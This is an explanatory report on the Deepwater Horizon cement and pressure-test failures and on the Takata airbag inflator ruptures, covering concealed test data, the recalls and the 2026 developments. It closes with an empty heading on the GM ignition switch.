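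To test for this, a technician foams a sample, pours it into a cylinder, lets it harden and measures its density at the top and bottom. If the readings differ, the bubbles have moved. If they are equal but well above the target, either gas has escaped or the sample never foamed properly. The industry's guidance has no numerical pass mark, so laboratory staff have to use their judgement.

Halliburton ran four of these tests. The table gives densities in pounds per gallon; the target was 14.5. Retarder is a chemical that slows setting, and conditioning is the time the laboratory spent stirring the cement, usually with heat, before adding gas.

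| Approximate date, 2010 | Top | Bottom | Retarder (gallons per sack) | Conditioning | Commission staff's verdict | Result reached BP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 February | 16.8 | 17.6 | 0.20 | None | Unstable | Not before the blowout |
| 17 February | 15.9 | 15.9 | 0.20 | 2 hours | Unstable | 8 March |
| 13 April | 15.7 | 15.1 | 0.08 | 1.5 hours | Unstable | Never |
| 18 April | 15.0 | 15.0 | 0.08 or 0.09 (the staff gave both) | 3 hours | Arguable | 26 April |

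Jesse Gagliano, the Halliburton engineer in charge of the cement, e-mailed the February laboratory report to BP on 8 March. The report included only the second foam test, whose two densities matched and so looked better than the first pair, and it wrongly stated that the laboratory had not conditioned the sample. Anyone who compared 15.9 with the target could have seen that the test had failed. But Halliburton listed the result among other technical data, in different units and with no pass mark, and nobody at BP asked about it. Also on 8 March, BP's own cementing expert warned Morel that the oil in the drilling mud could destabilise foamed cement. BP's team did not ask him to review the recipe before the accident.

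Gagliano sent the same report again on 1 April, after Morel had asked for tests well in advance. Gagliano ordered new tests on about 12 April, and the first of these also failed. On 17 April he sent BP two more laboratory reports, which contained no foam results but helped BP decide how much retarder to use. Morel chose the larger amount, accepting "the added risk of having issues with the nitrogen" in exchange for more time to pump the cement. He knew that the extra retarder could make the foam less stable, but not that the recipe had just failed a foam test.

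The last result is doubtful for two reasons. Both density readings were 15.0 pounds per gallon, half a pound above the target. Either some gas had escaped, though perhaps not enough to call the foam unstable, or the foam was too heavy from the start, in which case industry guidance calls for a new recipe. The laboratory had also conditioned this sample the longest, stirring the cement for three hours at 180°F before adding nitrogen. Experts told the commission's staff that this favoured a pass, and rig crews do not usually condition cement before adding nitrogen.

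It is also uncertain whether anyone at Halliburton read the result in time. The laboratory apparently started the test at 2:15 a.m. on 18 April. Halliburton once said publicly that the test took 48 hours, in which case it would have ended after the crew finished pumping the cement at 12:35 a.m. on 20 April. Eight months after the blowout, its lawyers said that Gagliano had received an automatic e-mail at 4:14 p.m. on 19 April saying that the tests were finished. They produced a spreadsheet that the commission's staff could not decipher, and no witness to explain it. Even if the e-mail existed, it would not show that an engineer looked at the numbers.

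The Los Angeles Times' *Tests warned of cement problems before well's blowout* (2010) reports that Halliburton called the first April test "irrelevant" because the laboratory had used the wrong amount of cement blend, and said that BP knew about the problem. Halliburton also said that BP had changed the recipe after the second April test, and that nobody had tested the foam stability of the final version. This defence spreads the blame, but it also means that Halliburton pumped the cement without that test.

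### Chevron's tests

The commission wanted an independent check of the cement, and Chevron agreed to do it in its Houston laboratory. The original cement had sunk with the rig, so Halliburton supplied stock materials of the same kinds. *Cement Testing Results* (2010), by Chevron's cementing team leader, Craig Gardner, explains that his staff tried a range of methods because Halliburton refused to say exactly how it had run its own tests.

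None of the nine tests produced a stable foam. In some, Chevron's staff added gas straight after mixing, and in others they first conditioned the cement for 20 minutes or three hours. In the seventh test, the foam started at 14.7 pounds per gallon, but after standing for two hours it weighed 15.0 at the top and 16.4 at the bottom. The eighth test used cement from a different source, in case Halliburton's sample was at fault, and the result was no better. Even without gas, the heavier material in the slurry often settled. Cubes left to harden for a strength test lost about half an inch of their two-inch height, so the staff abandoned that test.

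Halliburton objected that Chevron had tested a different mixture. Its own tests had used the blend of cement and additives from the rig, and a court order to preserve evidence prevented it from giving that blend to the commission, as Snow (2010) reported in *Tests suggest Macondo cement was unstable, commission told*. Halliburton also called the February tests preliminary, because engineers did not yet know the final depth, temperature and pressure.

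The objection has some merit. The two sets of materials came from different batches, and Chevron did its three-hour conditioning at 135°F rather than 180°F. But many of Chevron's other measurements agreed with Halliburton's, and three of Halliburton's four tests on material from the rig had failed. The February failures were also reason to change the recipe then, regardless of the final well conditions. The government took custody of the roughly 1.5 gallons of rig blend that Halliburton still had, but experts thought it had probably deteriorated too much to settle the matter.

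BP had also commissioned tests from a laboratory called CSI. Halliburton would not give CSI its proprietary additives, so the laboratory used substitutes. Halliburton then criticised the results because CSI had used the wrong formula, according to WBUR (2010).

These tests make it likely that the foam was unstable, but they do not prove that this caused the cement to fail. BP had pumped an unusually small volume of cement, slowly, after trouble with a valve at the bottom of the pipe. Gagliano had recommended 21 centralisers, devices that keep the pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement flows evenly around it, but BP used six. BP also saved more than $100,000 by cancelling a survey that might have revealed gaps in the cement. The commission's staff concluded that the exact reason for the failure might never be known.

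### How the crew explained away 1,400 psi

The negative-pressure test was the only pressure test that could check the cement at the bottom of the well. The crew had to pump seawater down the drill pipe to push the mud above the blowout preventer, close a rubber seal around the pipe, release the pressure in the pipe, and wait. In a sound well, the pressure stays at zero and no more fluid comes out.

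At about 5 p.m. on 20 April the crew could reduce the pressure only to 260 psi, and it rose to 1,262 psi when they closed the pipe. They then saw that the fluid level in the riser was dropping because the seal was leaking, and they tightened the seal. The leak could have explained the odd readings up to that point. On the second attempt the pressure fell to zero, but about 15 barrels of water came out. A calculation would have predicted three to five barrels, but nobody had done one. When the crew closed the pipe, the pressure rose to at least 773 psi. They released it a third time, and it rose to 1,400 psi over the next 30 to 40 minutes.

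Engineers later worked out that this was about what they would expect if there had been no cement at the bottom.

The two BP managers on the rig, Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, discussed the reading with the Transocean crew. According to BP's witnesses, Jason Anderson, a Transocean supervisor, attributed it to a "bladder effect", in which heavy mud in the riser pressed down on the rubber seal and the seal passed the pressure into the well below. "This happens all the time," he reportedly said. Every expert the commission's staff consulted said there was no such effect. Even if there were, the pressure would not have returned after the crew released it, and it had returned three times.

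Vidrine was worried enough to ask for another test, this time on the kill line, a narrow pipe that connects the rig with the blowout preventer. The kill line and the drill pipe led into the same well, so their pressures should have matched. The crew opened the kill line, saw almost no flow and watched its pressure stay at zero for 30 minutes. The drill pipe still read 1,400 psi. By about 8 p.m. everyone present had apparently accepted the kill-line result and disregarded the drill-pipe pressure.

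The kill line may have been blocked by a thick fluid that BP had used to separate seawater from mud. Some of this fluid had leaked below the seal. BP had used 454 barrels of it, made of leftover material designed to plug cracks in rock. Pumping it through the well let BP dump it overboard under an exemption for drilling fluids, rather than ship it ashore as hazardous waste. The crew may instead have left a valve closed by mistake, or gas and water may have formed solid crystals in the line.

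Nobody had told the crew what result would count as a pass. BP's written instructions did not say what pressures to expect or what to do if the test failed, Transocean did not train its staff to interpret the test, and the regulator did not require it. Kaluza and Vidrine could have called BP's engineers in Houston for advice before accepting the result. Shortly before 9 p.m., Vidrine told Hafle by phone that there had been a problem with the test but that they had resolved it.

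The story of the bladder effect comes almost entirely from BP's side. Anderson and the other Transocean men who took part in the discussion died in the explosion. Kaluza and Vidrine declined to speak to the commission's staff, who relied on notes from BP's own interviews and on the testimony of a BP trainee. Transocean disputed these accounts. But after the accident Kaluza sent BP's managers an e-mail defending the theory, which suggests that at least one of the people responsible believed it.

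### The last hour

At 8:02 p.m. the crew began replacing the rest of the mud with seawater. By about 8:50 p.m. the remaining fluid was too light to hold back the oil and gas. From 9:01 p.m. the pressure in the drill pipe rose by about 100 psi in seven minutes, when it should have been falling. After the crew stopped the pumps at 9:08 p.m., the pressure rose another 250 psi, although nothing should have been moving in the well.

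Other work on the rig made the readings harder to interpret. The crew emptied tanks into the ones they normally watched for extra fluid, and cranes rocked the rig. Once the crew began sending the returning fluid overboard, it bypassed Sperry Drilling's flow meter. The instruments had no automatic alarms, and staff had to do simple subtractions by hand. BP's investigators later turned the pressure chart on its side and enlarged it to make the changes visible. On the rig, the first rise in pressure would have looked slight on the trend lines, but it was probably easy to see on the numerical displays.

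At 9:30 p.m., driller Dewey Revette and Anderson noticed that the pressures in the drill pipe and the kill line did not match, and stopped the pumps. Over the next five minutes, the pressure in the drill pipe rose by 550 psi. They released some of the pressure, but it rose again. They discussed the difference between the drill pipe and the kill line for about ten minutes without checking whether fluid was coming out of the well. Mud spilled onto the rig floor between 9:40 and 9:43, and gas exploded at 9:49.

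Crews do not expect a kick while abandoning a well. In a 2001 study of 48 deepwater kicks in the Gulf of Mexico, only one occurred at this stage. The Deepwater Horizon crew also believed that the well had just passed its pressure test.

Transocean had already seen a successful test mislead a crew. On 23 December 2009, after a successful negative-pressure test, one of its North Sea crews was replacing mud with seawater in a well for Shell when a barrier failed. Mud came up onto the rig, but the crew closed the well in time. Transocean's review described the crew as "blinkered" by the test. The company prepared a presentation on the event and sent an advisory to some of its North Sea rigs on 14 April 2010, six days before the explosion. The commission found no evidence that the Deepwater Horizon's crew had received either.

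Transocean argued that the North Sea event was irrelevant because it involved a different barrier at a different stage of work. The commission's final report, *Deep Water* (2011), called these differences largely cosmetic. A warning about tests might not have changed how the crew interpreted the 1,400 psi reading, but an hour later it could have prompted them to check for flow.

### The blowout preventer

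Anderson closed one of the blowout preventer's seals at about 9:41 p.m., but it did not fully stop the flow. The crew apparently closed the well a few minutes later with another seal or a ram. By then, gas had entered the riser above the blowout preventer, and nothing on the seabed could stop it from reaching the rig.

The blowout preventer should still have been able to stop the spill. Its blind shear rams were blades meant to cut the drill pipe and seal the well, and an automatic system was supposed to close them if the rig lost power, communication and hydraulic pressure. The government raised the blowout preventer in September 2010 and had Det Norske Veritas (DNV), a Norwegian engineering company, take it apart. DNV reported in March 2011 that the drill pipe had buckled and moved off centre, leaving part of it outside the blades, so they could not close completely. DNV thought the rams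 had most likely moved on the morning of 22 April, when an underwater vehicle triggered them.

In 2014 the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, agreed with DNV that the pipe had buckled but disagreed on much else. DNV had attributed the buckling mainly to the force of the flow. The board attributed it to the difference between the pressures inside and outside the pipe, which could buckle the pipe even after a crew had sealed the well. The board also concluded that the automatic system had probably closed the rams on the night of the explosion, and that the rams had punctured the bent pipe and made the spill worse.

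According to the board, that automatic system had two control units, either of which could close the rams. Incorrect wiring had drained a battery in one unit, which disabled it. The other unit also had a wiring fault, which made two coils in a valve work against each other. But a second battery had also run down, so only one coil received power and the valve opened. The dead battery had cancelled out the valve's wiring fault, and routine tests had revealed neither.

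If the rams did not move until 22 April, better maintenance of the automatic system might have stopped the spill early. If they moved on the first night, the system worked as designed, and the more serious flaw was that the blades could not cut an off-centre pipe. In either case, sealing the well with the rams would not have saved the men on the rig, because the gas was already above the rams.

### Assembling the record

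BP published its own investigation on 8 September 2010. Its eight findings spread the responsibility among BP, Transocean and Halliburton. BP had an interest in sharing the blame, but its investigators had interviewed Kaluza and Vidrine before the two men stopped talking, and the company gave the commission access to supporting documents. Sperry Drilling's data survived because the rig had been transmitting them to shore, but Transocean's separate records sank with the rig.

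Fred Bartlit, the commission's chief counsel, had no subpoena power. He asked Halliburton for cement samples, and when he saw Chevron's first results, he asked for all of Halliburton's test data as well. Halliburton had said publicly that its tests indicated the cement was stable. The documents it handed over showed the three failures, and on 28 October Bartlit set them out in a public letter to the commissioners. Halliburton's shares fell as much as 16 per cent that day and closed down 8 per cent.

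Bartlit wrote that both companies had results in March indicating instability, and that "neither acted upon that data", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Tests before Deepwater Horizon explosion showed faulty cement, panel says*. Edward Markey, who chaired a congressional subcommittee on energy, went further, saying the companies had known the cement could fail. But Bartlit found no sign that Halliburton had pointed out the foam result or that BP had raised questions about it, so BP had the result but may not have understood it.

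Bartlit and his deputy Sean Grimsley questioned representatives of the three companies at a televised hearing in November, according to *Fred Bartlit and Sean Grimsley Present Preliminary Findings* (2010), a notice from Bartlit's law firm, Bartlit Beck. Richard Vargo, a Halliburton cementing expert, testified that he would not choose to use that cement. Afterwards Halliburton refused to let the staff record interviews with Gagliano or his supervisors, saying that the staff were now only defending their conclusions. The commission published its final report on 11 January 2011, and Bartlit's longer one followed in February.

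The commission could only request evidence, while prosecutors and a court could compel it. In 2013 Halliburton pleaded guilty to destroying evidence. After the blowout, it had publicly blamed BP for using too few centralisers. In May 2010 a Halliburton manager had a colleague run computer simulations, which showed little difference between using six centralisers and 21. He told the colleague to delete the results, and later had a second employee delete similar ones. Investigators could not recover the originals. The company paid the maximum fine of $200,000 and separately gave $55 million to a wildlife foundation.

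In September 2014 Carl Barbier, the federal judge in New Orleans who heard the civil claims, assigned 67 per cent of the fault to BP, 30 per cent to Transocean and 3 per cent to Halliburton. He found that BP had been grossly negligent, which almost quadrupled the maximum penalty per barrel of oil spilled. Halliburton's share looks small given the attention its cement tests had received. A court dividing fault has to decide who controlled each decision, and BP had the final say on the well's design and the negative-pressure test.

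### Fragments, accepted risk or concealment

The best evidence that Halliburton concealed the problem before the accident is its selective reporting. It left out the worst February result and the failed April one, and gave BP a number from each period only when it was less bad or too late to use. The commission's staff also thought that Halliburton would have produced its witnesses if they had helped its case. But the result Halliburton sent in March was a failure by any reasonable standard, which would have been an odd choice for someone trying to hide the problem. The staff suggested that the engineers responsible may instead not have seen the results or grasped their importance, or may have seen them and thought them acceptable. The evidence does not rule out either possibility.

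Halliburton concealed evidence by deleting the simulations, and it pleaded guilty to doing so. But it had run them after the blowout, and they would have weakened its case against BP rather than revealed a fault in its cement. BP pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress over its estimates of how much oil was leaking. Neither plea establishes that anyone hid the danger from the crew.

BP's engineers had reasons to check Halliburton's work. A consultant they hired in 2007 had described Halliburton's laboratory reports as often incomplete and difficult to evaluate. The engineers had also complained that Gagliano started tests too late, and had asked Halliburton to replace him. On the day of the explosion, they were still discussing how to manage him. They accepted some risks, such as the extra retarder and the early removal of the mud, but one at a time and without the failed test results in front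 of them. A BP representative later said that the company had not appreciated the importance of the foam tests.

Most of the evidence therefore fits a pattern in which people each held part of the information but did not combine it. The North Sea warning, which stayed in another part of Transocean, also fits this pattern. Nobody seems to have known about the wiring faults in the blowout preventer, which are the closest match at Macondo to a hidden flaw in a finished product.

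Hindsight makes the cement results look more decisive than they would have seemed in April 2010. Bartlit pointed out in his letter that cement often fails even in good conditions, and that crews test for this because they can usually repair it. An engineer who read the failed foam tests correctly might have expected a delay and an expensive repair, but not an explosion. The 1,400 psi reading was different because it came from the well itself, on a gauge that the people in charge were watching, about three hours before the gas caught fire.

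## Takata airbags and the GM ignition switch, 2000 to 2026

Employees at the airbag supplier Takata altered test results for years, and in 2017 the company pleaded guilty to fraud. Its inflators have killed 28 people in the United States by firing pieces of metal at them, in some cases after minor crashes, according to NHTSA, the American car-safety regulator. General Motors (GM) had evidence of a deadly fault in an ignition switch for about a decade before it recalled the cars. A bereaved family's lawsuit helped to expose the fault.

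### How an inflator bursts

Takata, one of the world's three largest airbag makers, originally used a propellant containing the compound tetrazole. *Danger Behind the Wheel* (2015), a report by the Senate Commerce Committee's Democratic staff, describes the company's switch to ammonium nitrate at the start of the 2000s, which allowed smaller, cheaper inflators that gave off less toxic fumes.

Ammonium nitrate readily absorbs water, and its crystals change form and volume at temperatures that a parked car reaches on a warm day. Takata added a stabiliser to counter the crystal changes, so engineers call the product phase-stabilised ammonium nitrate. But many Takata inflators contained no drying agent to absorb moisture.

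In a hot, humid climate, water vapour seeps into the canister over several years, possibly past an O-ring seal. The moisture and the daily cycle of heating and cooling slowly open tiny pores in the propellant tablets and wafers, lowering their density. In a crash, the damaged propellant burns inside the pores as well as on its outer surface, and makes gas faster than the canister's vents can release it. The pressure tears the steel apart, and fragments pass through the fabric cushion towards the occupant.

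The standard relation for a burning solid propellant explains why pores are so dangerous:

mass of gas per second = ρ × A × aPⁿ

Here ρ is the propellant's density, A is the burning area, P is the surrounding pressure, and a and n are constants of the propellant. The term aPⁿ is the speed at which the flame burns into the solid. Lower density alone would slightly reduce the gas produced. But a less dense propellant has more empty space inside it, and once hot gas gets into that space, A can grow far more than ρ has shrunk.

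Higher pressure also speeds up the flame, which makes more gas and raises the pressure again. Gas leaves through the vents at a rate roughly proportional to the pressure P, so the pressure settles where gas escapes as fast as it forms. At that point kP = ρAaPⁿ, where k is a constant for the vents, ρ is the propellant's density, A is its burning area and aPⁿ is its burn rate. The pressure is therefore proportional to (ρA) raised to the power 1/(1 − n). If n is 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, propellant that had lost 5 per cent of its density and doubled its burning area would reach (0.95 × 2)², or about 3.6 times, the normal pressure. A canister built to withstand twice the normal pressure would burst. A real inflator burns out so quickly that the pressure may never settle, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

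A propellant tablet pressed too lightly has pores from the start. Low density can therefore come from either poor manufacture or aging, and for years Takata's engineers mostly blamed manufacture.

### The record before the first recall

According to an addendum to the Senate Commerce Committee's first report (2016), Takata's representatives told committee staff that the worst manipulation of test data happened in 2000. Takata assembled the inflators that it would recall first in the same year. In 2002, its plant in Monclova, Mexico, was recording 60 to 80 defects per million inflators shipped, six to eight times the company's limit.

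The first known rupture on the road was in a BMW in Switzerland in 2003. Takata concluded that the 17-month-old inflator contained too much propellant. In 2004 the airbag in a 2002 Honda Accord ruptured in Alabama, and Takata tentatively blamed either the same mistake or a bad seal. Honda reported the case to NHTSA, one of 245 such reports of deaths and injuries the agency received that year. Honda said Takata had assured it that the rupture was an anomaly. Both inflators were probably too new for humidity to have done much damage, so Takata may have been right to look for another cause.

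Takata's next step is in dispute. Two former employees told *The New York Times* in November 2014 that the company had secretly tested 50 inflators from scrapped cars after the Alabama rupture. They said two inflators cracked, and engineers began designing a fix before executives stopped the work and ordered technicians to delete the data. Takata told the committee that it had tested no airbags from scrapyards in 2004. The committee's staff reported both accounts without choosing between them.

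If the former employees are right, Takata had strong evidence of a defect a decade before the large recalls. Two failures in 50 tests suggest a failure rate of 4 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.5 to 14 per cent. Even a rate of 0.5 per cent would mean 5,000 failures in a million deployments. An engineer might have doubted whether inflators from wrecked cars were typical, but that would have been a reason to test more inflators.

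The evidence about altered data is firmer because some of it is in writing. On 6 January 2005 Bob Schubert, an airbag production engineer at Takata, sent a memo to the vice-president in charge of engineering and quality. He listed eight changes, which he described as "not trivial", that colleagues had made to test reports on the PSDI-5 inflator before customers saw them. The colleagues had reported failing tests as passes and omitted other results. They had sometimes changed or deleted results that were within the customer's limits, without explaining why.

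Carmakers recalled more than four million PSDI-5 inflators in 2015 and 2016. Takata maintained that the changes Schubert had listed were not directly related to the ruptures or to those recalls.

Other employees made similar complaints. In 2004 an engineering manager in Michigan asked how to stop colleagues from selectively modifying the data they sent to Asian customers. Takata said it could find no evidence that anyone had altered data on the inflator he was discussing. In 2006 another manager wrote that colleagues had cherry-picked test reports and intimidated someone into creating "fictitious" ones. Takata replied that this manager had no first-hand knowledge and that the allegations were overblown.

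In a patent application filed in October 2006, Takata explained that moisture could enter the propellant during manufacture and after the inflator was in a car. People in the company therefore understood at least part of the danger two years before the first recall. The application does not show that they knew how much damage the moisture was doing in cars already on the road.

### Seven years of recalls

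In the first half of 2007, airbags ruptured in three 2001 Honda Civics. Takata had assembled all three inflators between 31 October and 15 November 2000. Its engineers suggested that two manufacturing processes that overlapped in those weeks had left the propellant damp. They thought temperature changes in the car then lowered the propellant's density and made it burn too aggressively. Investigators reached a similar explanation eight years later, but Takata's engineers had attributed the moisture to the factory, which implied that the danger was limited to a few weeks' production.

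Takata shared the analysis with Honda in September 2007. It then tested inflators from scrapyards and from Honda, without a clear result, and recommended a recall only after a fourth rupture. Honda announced the recall in November 2008. Meanwhile, according to press reports, Honda settled with the victims of the first three ruptures for undisclosed sums.

The first known death in the United States came six months after that recall, in May 2009, when the airbag in 18-year-old Ashley Parham's Honda Accord ruptured in Oklahoma. A second driver died that December. Over the next six years, the recalls kept growing because inflators failed outside the limits that Takata and the carmakers had set for each recall.

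| Date | Explanation at the time | Coverage in the United States | Evidence that it was too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2008 | Damp propellant from a few weeks in late 2000 | 3,940 Honda vehicles | Failures in inflators made outside those weeks |
| July 2009 | Low-density tablets made on one press up to February 2001 | About 440,000 Honda vehicles | Low density in tablets made later |
| February 2010 | The same press, whatever the date | An expansion of the 2009 recall | About 2,400 replacement inflators that Honda could not account for |
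| April and December 2011 | Any vehicle that might have received one of those 2,400 | 833,277 Honda vehicles, then 272,779 more | Ruptures in passenger-side airbags |
| April 2013 | Propellant pressed too lightly in Washington state, or exposed to moisture in Mexico | Some passenger-side airbags from six carmakers | Six ruptures in Florida and Puerto Rico outside the recalls |
| June 2014 | Humidity, perhaps combined with manufacturing faults | Vehicles in Florida, Puerto Rico, Hawaii and the Virgin Islands | A rupture outside those areas |
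| May 2015 | Years of heat and humidity, with design and manufacturing also playing a part | Nearly 34 million inflators | At least 35 million more, which NHTSA added in May 2016 |

Some of this was ordinary investigation. Engineers who have seen four ruptures, all in parts from the same few weeks, have good reason to suspect those weeks. But Takata's measurements were unreliable. In 2009 it realised that the way it had calculated density in 2000 and 2001 could have given invalid results. By June 2014 it also could not say with certainty which batch of propellant had gone into which inflator. Honda had a similar problem in April 2011, when it recalled about 350 vehicles for each replacement inflator it could not trace.

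In March 2013 Takata asked one of its directors to meet a carmaker and explain which vehicles had the fault. He wrote in his notes that the basis for limiting part of the recall was "a blatant misrepresentation of the production records", and that the limit might leave dangerous inflators on the road. He told the senior vice-president for quality and the head of human resources, and refused to attend the meeting. According to his notes, the company sent someone else.

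In November 2009 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Honda had carried out its airbag recalls in time and included enough cars. It closed the inquiry six months later, satisfied on both points. It did not open another until June 2014, although in 2013 Takata had reported a defect affecting six carmakers. NHTSA's defects office had only 51 people to cover about 250 million vehicles. A government audit in June 2015 found that the office could not analyse its data well enough to spot trends.

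NHTSA also had incomplete data. In January 2015 it fined Honda $70 million for failing to submit early-warning reports of deaths and injuries and to report warranty claims.

### Forcing the files open

Injuries from a ruptured airbag inflator do not always look like the result of a car defect. In his speech *Takata Airbags* (2016), Senator Bill Nelson of Florida described a death near Orlando in which police found a woman in her car at an intersection with her neck cut and at first thought someone had murdered her.

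Reporters obtained some of Takata's files before the regulator did. On 17 October 2014 Reuters published e-mails from the Monclova plant, including one from March 2011 in which a supervisor complained of "defects and defects and defects". Thirteen days later NHTSA sent Takata a special order, the equivalent of a subpoena. It demanded the documents Reuters had cited and required a company officer to sign the answers under oath. In February 2015 NHTSA began fining Takata $14,000 a day for incomplete responses. Takata replied that it had already handed over almost 2.5 million pages.

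NHTSA also ordered Takata to preserve the inflators that came back from recalled cars and to set aside 10 per cent for plaintiffs, who could have them tested independently. Without that order, Takata would have controlled the most important physical evidence against it.

The committee held a hearing in November 2014, but Takata's witness could not answer questions about the chemicals in its airbags. The senators then demanded documents, and the staff reviewed more than 13,000. These included e-mails from 2011 about global safety audits that Takata had stopped in 2009 for financial reasons. When the audits resumed, the safety director found contaminated propellant stored near good material at Monclova, and noted that he would not share his report with headquarters in Tokyo. Before his next visit, a plant official admitted that the plant had no safety committee and suggested presenting weekly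 staff meetings as evidence of one.

In 2010, after two people had died, Takata's engineers in the United States found weak welds in an experimental inflator. They wrote in a presentation that colleagues in Japan had altered the results and reported good ones to Honda. Takata said the design never went into production.

The Senate Commerce Committee's staff selected extracts from these documents to argue that Takata had a poor safety culture. Many concern bad welds, dropped boxes of inflators and chewing gum inside an inflator, none of which would explain why older airbags ruptured in humid states. The extracts are better evidence of how Takata treated warnings than of what caused the deaths.

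To find the cause, ten carmakers formed a coalition in December 2014 and hired the rocket maker Orbital ATK. Its engineers reported in February 2016 that inflators ruptured only when they used ammonium nitrate propellant without a drying agent, had an assembly that let moisture in, and had gone through years of temperature cycles in the presence of moisture. Takata said this was consistent with its own findings and those of the Fraunhofer research institute in Germany, according to *U.S. Lawmakers Say Takata Manipulated Data to Hide Airbag Faults*, a Reuters report in Fortune (2016). The study did not cover inflators with a drying agent, which carmakers were still installing.

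Takata had already test-fired thousands of returned inflators. At a 2015 House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing, a member complained that the company had tested more than 30,000 in a year without a clear answer, and that nobody else was doing such tests. Rupture rates varied widely between groups of inflators. In June 2016 NHTSA announced that as many as half of the inflators from certain Honda and Acura cars of model years 2001 to 2003 had ruptured in laboratory tests.

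At that rate, anyone who fired five of these inflators would have had a 97 per cent chance of seeing at least one burst. A few tests on old inflators from hot, humid places could therefore reveal more than the thousands of tests on new inflators that the rule of three would require.

In January 2017 the Justice Department announced that Takata would plead guilty to wire fraud and pay $1 billion, and the company entered the plea in February. The total consisted of a $25 million fine, $125 million for injured people and $850 million for carmakers. Takata admitted that, starting in about 2000, it had deceived carmakers with false test reports. Prosecutors also charged three former executives, all of whom were in Japan. Takata filed for bankruptcy in June 2017.

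### Concealed test results and a fault that grew with age

Takata's main defence was that the altered data had not caused the deaths. In February 2016 its spokesman called the data handling "entirely inexcusable", but said problems with the original validation tests were not the root cause of the ruptures. The defence has some merit, because an honest report on a new inflator would probably have shown nothing about its condition after ten years in Florida.

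Carmakers relied on Takata's false reports when they chose its inflators. A carmaker that had seen the real failures might have asked for more tests or bought from another supplier. The false reports also made later investigation harder, because Takata's engineers had to decide which inflators were dangerous using records that some of their colleagues did not trust.

Takata's guilty plea establishes that people at the company knew about failed tests and concealed them from customers. It does not establish that anyone understood how humidity would damage the propellant, which prosecutors did not have to prove. The documents are consistent with people at Takata each having only part of the evidence about that damage, at least until 2007. The company had patent applications about moisture, a handful of ruptures and doubtful density figures, but its engineers did not put them together into a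 warning about every inflator of that kind.

This makes it hard to say what would have prevented the deaths. An honest report to Honda in 2000 might have kept the inflators out of its cars. Routine testing of old inflators would have found the damage even if nobody had lied, and NHTSA could have asked for it after the early recalls. But in 2010 the agency accepted Honda's explanation of why the earlier recalls had been too small.

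### The recalls in 2026

By NHTSA's count, ruptured Takata inflators have killed 28 people in the United States and allegedly injured at least 400. About 67 million Takata airbags are under recall there. Some news reports give that figure as the number of vehicles, but many cars have more than one of the airbags. Worldwide, carmakers have recalled more than 100 million vehicles with Takata inflators.

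NHTSA has had to warn drivers about Takata airbags without putting them off airbags in general. Its administrator, Mark Rosekind, told senators in 2015 that frontal airbags had saved 39,886 lives since 1987 (*Statement of National Highway Traffic Safety Administrator Mark R. Rosekind*). El Cronista reports that NHTSA tells owners of the most dangerous group of cars, certain 2001 to 2003 Honda and Acura models, to drive them only to a dealership for the repair.

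Some early repairs only postponed the problem, because dealers fitted new Takata inflators that also contained ammonium nitrate. NHTSA acknowledged that some would last several years but not the life of the car. Nelson complained in his speech that carmakers were replacing old "live grenades" with new ones. Honda later recalled 1.6 million vehicles that had received such replacements (Associated Press, *Honda to recall 1.6M vehicles, finish Takata recalls early*, WHDH).

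Until late 2026, most of Takata's inflators with a drying agent were not recalled. Under the 2015 agreement between NHTSA and Takata, all inflators with ammonium nitrate would eventually have to be removed from cars unless Takata could show that they were safe in the long term. In 2020 NHTSA decided not to recall those with a drying agent for the time being, but required carmakers to keep monitoring them.

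On 20 November 2026 Honda and Toyota announced recalls of about 1.6 million vehicles with Takata airbag inflators, according to Reuters (*Honda, Toyota recall 1.6 million vehicles over Takata airbag rupture risk*, 2026). Honda's recall covers 810,592 vehicles from model years 2012 and 2013, originally sold or registered in 14 states and territories with hot, humid weather or large temperature swings. Toyota's covers 790,000 vehicles worldwide, including 314,000 in the United States. Neither company knew of any rupture, crash or injury involving these vehicles.

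NHTSA said the companies could act early because independent groups had analysed inflators and simulated how the propellant would degrade. Engineers can check an inflator for damaged propellant before it ruptures, so they do not have to wait for an accident. In 2008, Honda recalled fewer than 4,000 cars, and only after several inflators had ruptured.

Potter reported in *Honda And Toyota Recall 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Risk* that Honda planned to start sending letters to owners on 18 December and Toyota expected replacement parts by early 2027.

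Owners of older recalled cars are harder to find because the cars change hands and carmakers lose track of them. By the end of 2014, dealers had repaired only about 2 million of 17 million recalled vehicles. On 1 December 2026 Eric Green, the trustee of a fund that compensates Takata's victims, wrote to officials in 56 states and territories. He asked them to require the repair before an owner could renew a registration, pass a safety inspection or transfer a car, according to EconoTimes' *Takata Fund Trustee Urges States To Require Recall Completion* (2026). He also urged 19 carmakers to trace the current owners. In February NHTSA had reported that about 225,000 vehicles made by FCA, the American parent of Chrysler and Jeep, still needed the repair.

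Green's fund expects well over 100 more claims in the next five years, according to ClubAlfa's *Takata, millions of "ticking timebombs" are still on US roads* (2026). The fund believes young, elderly, poor and non-English-speaking drivers are more likely than others to be in unrepaired cars. Green's proposal would reach owners who never open a recall letter, but it might also take a car away from someone who depends on it if the parts were slow to arrive. No state had adopted the proposal when he wrote.

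### The DTN replacement inflators

A second group of airbag inflators has killed Americans since 2023. These are cheap Chinese replacements that repairers, not carmakers, install after a crash has set off the original airbag. NHTSA blames Jilin Province Detiannuo Automobile Safety System, known as DTN, and banned its inflators in April 2026 after deaths in ten crashes. On 27 August an eleventh person died, in a Chevrolet Equinox in Dallas, according to the Reuters report *Eleventh US motorist death tied to banned Chinese airbag component* in The Straits Times.

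NHTSA knows of 13 ruptures, 11 of them fatal, but the true share of fatal ruptures may be lower because the agency is more likely to learn of a rupture that kills someone. DTN replied that nobody could prove it had made the inflators or that defects had caused the accidents, and that it had never sold them directly to the American market.

The Takata recalls depended on production records, however poor, and on carmakers who could be ordered to pay for repairs. Nobody has a list of the cars with DTN inflators. NHTSA can ban the part and ask anyone whose car has had an airbag deployment since 2020 to have it inspected, but a later owner may not know about the crash. Better disclosure by carmakers would not help much, because the missing information is in repair shops and import records.

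### The GM ignition switch

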